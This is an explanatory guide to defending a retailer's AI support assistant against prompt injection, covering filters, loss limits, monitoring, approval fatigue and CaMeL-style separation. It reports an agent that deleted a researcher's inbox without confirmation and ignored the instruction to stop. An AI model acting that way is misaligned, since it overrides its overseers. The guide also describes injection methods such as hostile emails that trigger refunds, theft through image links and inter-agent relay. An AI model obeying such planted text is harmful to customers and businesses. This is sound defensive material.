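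These checks can't verify that the kettle was cracked or that the customer wanted a refund. A £45 refund on a genuine order passes all four rules, even if a hostile email prompted it. The checks are also exact only when the arguments are numbers, dates or choices from a list. If the tool sends an email, one argument is the text of the message. Code can check the recipient's address and the length of the text, but judging its content has the same statistical problems as the input filter.

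### Do filters protect an application or only reassure its owner?

Red Hat describes semantic filtering, usually by a second AI model, as the most common defence against prompt injection, but judges it inadequate in *Beyond guardrails*. Critics of filters worry less about missed attacks than about organisations relaxing other precautions once a filter is installed. A retailer that sees a filter advertised as "98% accurate" may decide that it can skip an adversarial test or let an assistant with access to the refund tool read unsolicited email.

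A misleading benchmark score could cause such a mistake. Liu notes that in a 2025 comparison, the company Mozilla.ai judged PIGuard effective against indirect injection based on BIPIA's email and table tasks. Liu then searched PIGuard's released training data and found the BIPIA inputs in it. A reader who relied on the BIPIA score alone would not have known that PIGuard misses almost every attack in AgentDojo when its threshold is set to keep false alarms at 1%. None of these studies measured whether companies relax other controls after buying a filter, so it is unknown how common false assurance is.

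Liu calls a filter the cheapest defence to deploy. It is a small program that the retailer can add without changing the model or the rest of the assistant. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender each caught more than 70% of attacks in both agent environments while flagging less than 1% of harmless results. SC Media, in an article written with OWASP's collaboration, accepts that no patch can eliminate prompt injection but argues that layers of safeguards can significantly reduce the risk.

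Simple arithmetic partly supports that argument. Suppose 1% of attack attempts succeed against the unfiltered assistant, and a filter stops 90% of those. The success rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds falls from 63% to about 10%. That is a large benefit from a cheap component. But this calculation assumes that the filter catches attacks that would succeed against the model as often as it catches other attacks. In practice, the same unusual wording may defeat both the filter and the model.

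It also assumes that attackers don't learn from their failures. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that published defences weakened sharply against attackers who adapted to them. Liu therefore treats the newer study's detection rates as upper bounds. Adaptation doesn't affect the false positive rates, because honest customers aren't trying to defeat the filter.

A filter therefore helps most against people who copy published attacks and give up when they fail, and least against someone who studies the retailer's assistant specifically. The retailer can reasonably install one to reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, provided it measures false alarms and chooses a mild response to alarms, such as sending the conversation to a member of staff instead of ending it. The rules that protect customers' addresses and the retailer's money should be exact and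 should hold without the filter. Testers can check this by switching the filter off and repeating their attacks.

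## What do monitoring and limited permissions add when input checks fail?

OWASP's 2026 list advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. Infosecurity Magazine reports advice that the most effective defence is to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach. The retailer therefore needs a plan for when a hostile email passes every input check and the assistant acts on it.

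### What a successful attack can cost

Suppose such an email makes the assistant issue refunds that nobody requested. The retailer's code allows at most r refunds in any 60 minutes, each of at most a pounds, and a member of staff ends the attack after t hours. The loss L then has a ceiling:

L ≤ r × a × t.

With 10 refunds an hour of £50 each, the attacker can take at most £500 an hour. If the retailer notices and stops the attack after 6 hours, it loses at most £3,000. If it takes a week, or 168 hours, the loss can reach £84,000.

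Permissions set the £500 an hour, and monitoring sets the number of hours. The table adds a looser limit for comparison.

| Limit in the code | Stopped after 6 hours | Stopped after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 refunds an hour of £50 | £3,000 | £84,000 |
| 100 refunds an hour of £50 | £30,000 | £840,000 |

Stopping the attack in 6 hours instead of a week saves up to £81,000 under the tighter limit and up to £810,000 under the looser one. The maximum loss is proportional to both the limit and the attack's duration, so monitoring and tight permissions each save the most when the other is weak or absent.

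A slow attack can do as much damage as a fast one. An attacker who takes two refunds an hour, hidden among legitimate ones, collects £100 an hour. If nobody notices for five weeks, the loss again reaches £84,000.

If only a person can renew a tool's budget, the maximum loss doesn't depend on how long an attack goes unnoticed. Suppose the refund tool switches itself off after paying out £2,000 and stays off until a member of staff has checked those refunds. The business then loses at most £2,000 before somebody looks, provided the limit covers all accounts combined. However, honest customers have to wait whenever the budget runs out, and an attacker can exhaust it deliberately to make them wait.

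This calculation applies better to financial losses than to data leaks, because nobody can undo a leak. For personal data, limiting how many records the assistant can read matters more than noticing the leak quickly.

### What to record, and when to raise an alarm

Monitoring starts with records that let staff reconstruct a single request. For each refund, the retailer's log should hold:

- the customer's messages and the account that sent them;
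- every retrieved email, review or help page, with its source;
- the versions of the model, system prompt and tools;
- every tool call, with its arguments, its result and any check that refused it;
- the reply that the customer saw;
- the cost of the computation.

These entries should share a request number. Without one, staff may find an odd refund in the payment records but not the email that led to it. VA similarly couldn't identify which patient records were written with the help of a chat tool.

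Log entries can be difficult to connect when they are scattered across separate systems. The retailer's website, model supplier and payment company, for example, may each hold part of the evidence. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) identified scattered logs as one obstacle in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They reviewed 87 papers for NIST and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

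Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system works as intended, runs reliably, serves its users well, resists attack, follows the rules and benefits people more widely. A refund attack falls under security monitoring, but the retailer might first notice it elsewhere, for example in a sales report that shows twice the usual number of kettle refunds.

An alert needs a threshold, and workshop participants said that the field lacks established baselines for choosing one. The retailer can start with a simple probability estimate. If honest customers receive four refunds an hour on average, independently of one another, then 10 or more will occur by chance in about 0.8% of hours. An alert at 10 would produce a false alarm roughly every five days, while an alert at seven would produce two or three a day. Real refunds are less regular, because customers sleep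 at night and a faulty batch of kettles can prompt many requests at once, so the retailer should set thresholds from its own records.

Other alerts can look for events that should almost never happen:

- a refund in a session where the customer never mentioned one;
- an attempt to look up another customer's order, even if the code refused it;
- a web address in a reply that appears in none of the retailer's own pages;
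- a single request that triggers dozens of tool calls.

These rules check what the assistant did rather than how a message was worded, so they avoid much of the false-alarm problem that input filters have when attacks are rare.

Some vendors try to detect attacks before they begin. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, recommends watching for people who probe an assistant by asking which tools it has, what it refuses and which roles exist. Akamai, Meiri's employer, plans to sell a detector for such questions, but Meiri gives no false alarm rate for it. Honest customers may also ask what the assistant can do, so it would be better to watch the rest of the session more closely than to end it.

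### Who responds, and how to stop the assistant

An alert helps only if someone reads it and can act on it. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The retailer should name a person on call who is authorized to switch off the refund tool without approval, and a deputy for when that person is unavailable.

The switch has to work outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without asking, and didn't stop when told to. The retailer's staff should therefore revoke the assistant's access to the payment system instead of telling it to stop in the chat.

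The response could then go as follows:

1. The person on call disables the refund tool. The assistant can keep answering questions about opening hours, unless its replies are also unsafe.
2. Staff copy the relevant logs before any automatic deletion removes them.
3. They find the hostile email and remove it from the mailbox, the search index and any stored summaries, because a leftover copy could restart the attack.
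4. They search for other sessions that read the same text, cancel refunds where they can, and tell affected customers.
5. Developers reproduce the attack on the test copy, repair the fault and measure the attack success rate again.
6. Someone with authority over the assistant restores the tool.

Developers then add the hostile email to the tests they run before each release. Rao and colleagues describe feeding findings from real use back into testing as one of the main purposes of monitoring. An attempt that the refund checks blocked is also worth adding, since it shows what attackers try.

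Software can perform the first step automatically. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a set of design patterns for agents, includes rate limits and circuit breakers, which cut off calls to a failing service. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar rule. In automatic mode, it goes back to asking the user for permission if an automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and it can't make progress. A circuit breaker on the retailer's refund tool would act within seconds, but an attacker could trip it on purpose.

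### Delay and privacy

The six hours in the refund example might include one hour before an unusual pattern triggers the alert, four before anyone reads it, and one for a member of staff to understand it and disable the tool. Each hour costs up to £500. If an alert arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, those 63 hours alone can cost £31,500. A weekend rota would remove most of that wait, which a better detector would not shorten.

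Rao and colleagues report a concern that people can't keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems, which is a reason to automate the first response to an attack. They don't measure how long organisations take to notice or stop one.

Logs also create a privacy risk, because a complete log of the retailer's assistant is a second copy of customers' addresses, complaints and photographs that a thief or a curious employee could read. Replacing names with numbers doesn't fully solve this, because the times and details of someone's activities can still identify them. The retailer can mask card numbers and addresses, restrict who may read conversations, and delete the full text after, say, 30 days while keeping a bare record of tool calls for longer.

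Each of these measures makes some investigations harder. If the retailer deletes conversations after 30 days and discovers the slow attack after five weeks, it will still have a list of the refunds but may have lost the email that started them. It could keep the full text longer for only those sessions where the assistant paid out money, which are a small share of the total.

### Few tools and narrow permissions

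Restricting permissions in advance limits the harm an attacker can do when input checks fail. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool that only needs to read from a database but logs in with an account that can also change and delete records. Another of its examples is a tool that is meant to read one user's documents but uses a privileged account with access to everyone's. In both cases, an attacker who controls the model gains permissions the product never needed.

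OWASP recommends that the systems behind the tools check every request and decide whether to allow it. For the retailer, this means the order database gives the assistant read access to only one customer's orders, for one session. If the assistant has to send email, its tool can send only a fixed set of messages, and only to the address on the account. The component that sorts the support mailbox doesn't need a refund tool.

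A sandbox restricts the software's access to files, programs and the network, which limits what an attacker can reach after taking control of it. Blocking connections to unknown websites, for example, makes it harder to send stolen data out. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a hostile instruction can still put private data into a plausible message. The retailer therefore needs checks on each tool call as well as a sandbox, because an attack can use the routes the sandbox permits.

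Caps on computation work like the refund limit. If one request may trigger at most 20 tool calls at 2p each, those calls can't cost more than 40p. A daily cap on the whole application limits the retailer's costs if someone sends thousands of requests.

### Three safeguards that NVIDIA keeps finding absent

NVIDIA's AI red team has assessed dozens of AI applications, and the three faults it considers most significant are all missing safeguards.

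Many developers let an application run model-written code, for example to draw a chart, without enough isolation. An attacker who can influence the model may then be able to run programs inside the company's systems. NVIDIA recommends that the application treat the model's output as a request and match it to a short list of permitted functions. If a product must run new code, it should run it in a sandbox.

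Document search often lacks proper access control. The search index may copy permissions that were already wrong in the original files, or the developer may build it with an account that can read everything. Sometimes a file's owner withdraws access and the index takes days to reflect the change. Many applications also let too many people write to the index. If it includes a person's email, anyone who knows the address can add text to the index by sending a message. NVIDIA acknowledges that this is hard to fix because summarising email is useful. The company suggests keeping external messages as a separate source that users can exclude.

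The third missing safeguard is output handling. Some applications display any link or image in the model's reply, which can let an attacker receive private data through an image's address, as described earlier. NVIDIA recommends loading images only from approved sites, showing a link's full address before the browser opens it, and removing active content from replies. The retailer could go further by displaying replies as plain text and having its own code add any links.

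NVIDIA doesn't report how many applications had each fault, so its account can't show how common the faults are. It does show that a known remedy may go unused for a long time. A researcher publicly described data theft through images in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team still finds applications vulnerable to it. The team examines applications before they go into production, so its work is also evidence that somebody tested these products.

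### Does human approval work?

Human approval is a weaker safeguard for serious actions when people receive many requests, because they tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the prompts probably concern safe commands.

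In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier that reviews each action stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

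The check caught 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that the check allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The remaining 110 got past both.

Anthropic sells the product and gains if customers accept fewer prompts. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they owned. "Refund £500" is probably easier for a shop assistant to judge than a long command is for a programmer. But the drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

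Other researchers found similar problems outside that experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell them what the action would do to their files. (Some reports involved both.)

Yan's experiment suggests that rules people set in advance do not solve this. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately, another relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group that set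 rules than in the group that approved each action.

Most participants in that group had decided little beforehand. The group chose "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. No attacker prompted these actions, but the same approvals would have let an attacker's actions through.

The usual response is to ask people for approval less often and more clearly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Code would always refuse dangerous actions, always permit harmless ones, and send only the rest to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of every step, or only when an action would leave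 the sandbox. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

Some evidence supports this reply. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to read plans. But they may reject a plan because they would write the program differently, so these figures don't show that they would spot an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating what the user intended, describing the exact action and showing its consequence, in the hope of making consent "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

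For refunds up to £50, the retailer can use the customer confirmation button suggested earlier, placed beside the words "Refund £45 for one kettle to the card you paid with". Most customers will see that button once a year, so they are unlikely to tire of it. Staff approve larger refunds and see more requests. The retailer can measure their attention by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request they should reject. If they approve most of the fakes, the staff check isn't protecting much money.

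### Designs that keep hostile text from choosing actions

Approval and limits don't remove the basic weakness, because the model that reads a stranger's email still chooses the next action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six ways to approach this.

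| Pattern | How it works | What the application loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Requests that developers didn't foresee | A user can trigger any action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | The ability to change course after reading | Hostile data can alter the contents of a planned email |
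| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide neatly by document | A document can lie about itself |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | A planner that can respond to what the text says | The reading model can return false information |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the data | Steps that depend on surprises in the data | Hostile data can change the values in the program |
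| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Replies that fit the customer's wording | The message still affects the earlier steps |

One of the paper's case studies is a furniture retailer's support chatbot, for which the researchers suggest an action selector or context minimisation. They assume the chatbot searches mostly internal documents, without product reviews, so the main danger is the customer's own message. That assumption is false for the fictional retailer's assistant, which also reads reviews and a public mailbox, so it would need one of the designs that separate planning from reading as well.

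CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known design of that kind. It combines two models with an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs a program line by line. If a customer writes, "My kettle arrived cracked, as I explained by email. Please refund it," the design would work like this:

1. A privileged model reads the customer's message and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the kettle order, fetches the customer's emails, asks whether they report damage, and issues a refund if they do.
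2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the emails without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and answers yes or no.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before a tool runs, a policy examines those labels and allows or denies the call. The retailer's policy could require that the refund amount come from the order database and never from an email.

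A hostile email could make the quarantined model falsely answer "yes". It couldn't add a second refund or send the customer's address anywhere, because the program has no step that does either. But the design treats the customer's own message as trusted, so it doesn't stop a dishonest customer from asking for something improper, and the exact checks on amount and order are still necessary.

### How well the separation works

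*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with and without CaMeL, each on 949 attack cases in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with it.

Most of that improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. A retailer that uses a recent model would therefore see a much smaller gain on this benchmark. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the defence, though, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero doesn't mean it is immune.

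The few attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL exploited communication between agents. In a demonstration, one agent read a hostile database entry as data, then included it in a message to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole message as an instruction and sent job applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers built a version that passes instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it. The retailer would face the same problem if a mailbox agent passed its summaries to a refund agent.

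A defence that tracks the source of data also works better against attackers who adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite attacks after seeing which ones worked. This raised the attacks' success rate against the PIGuard filter from zero to 28.0% on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. Rewording an attack doesn't help against CaMeL if its policies are correct, because they depend on where a value came from, not on how the text reads.

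Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. With no defence, the original attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of tasks where the user let outside text determine the action (e.g. "do everything on my to-do list"), compared with 43.3% of tasks that the user had fully specified. The retailer can reduce this risk by never giving its assistant an instruction like "deal with the new emails".

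Separation is weaker against false data than against hostile instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that make an agent mistake false values for real ones. The attacks succeeded in 49.1% of attempts without a defence and 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone. Adding normal tracking of data sources lowered the rate only to 23.1%, because the software lost some of the source labels. Strict tracking reduced it to zero, but the researchers caution that complete policies are much harder to write for real products.

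### Do tight limits make the assistant useless?

CaMeL considerably reduces how much useful work a model completes. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced useful work more than any other defence on four of five models. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL also runs significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because the model has to write a whole program.

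Benchmarks with predictable tasks may understate the loss in completed tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on more open-ended work, and every defence that used GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended model. Many kept attack success rates low by blocking too much. An assistant that refuses one honest customer in seven may cost the retailer more in staff time and lost sales than the attacks it prevents would have.

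Other designs reduce task completion less. Progent restricts an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value back to the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests, each reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points, although some of these researchers also created ROPE. Neither design allowed more than 11% of attacks in any category of task on the models in the main comparison.

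Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current models, but they argue that developers can remove abilities that an agent built for one job doesn't need. The retailer's assistant looks up orders, explains the returns policy and refunds damaged goods. Developers can write most of those steps beforehand, so the assistant doesn't have to invent new procedures after reading an email.

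Simple limits also cost less than a complete redesign. If honest customers receive about four refunds an hour, a cap of 10 will rarely delay anyone. But after a faulty shipment, 30 customers might ask for refunds in the same hour, and 20 would have to wait for staff. The retailer can raise the cap for that afternoon, provided a person makes the change and the higher limit expires by evening.
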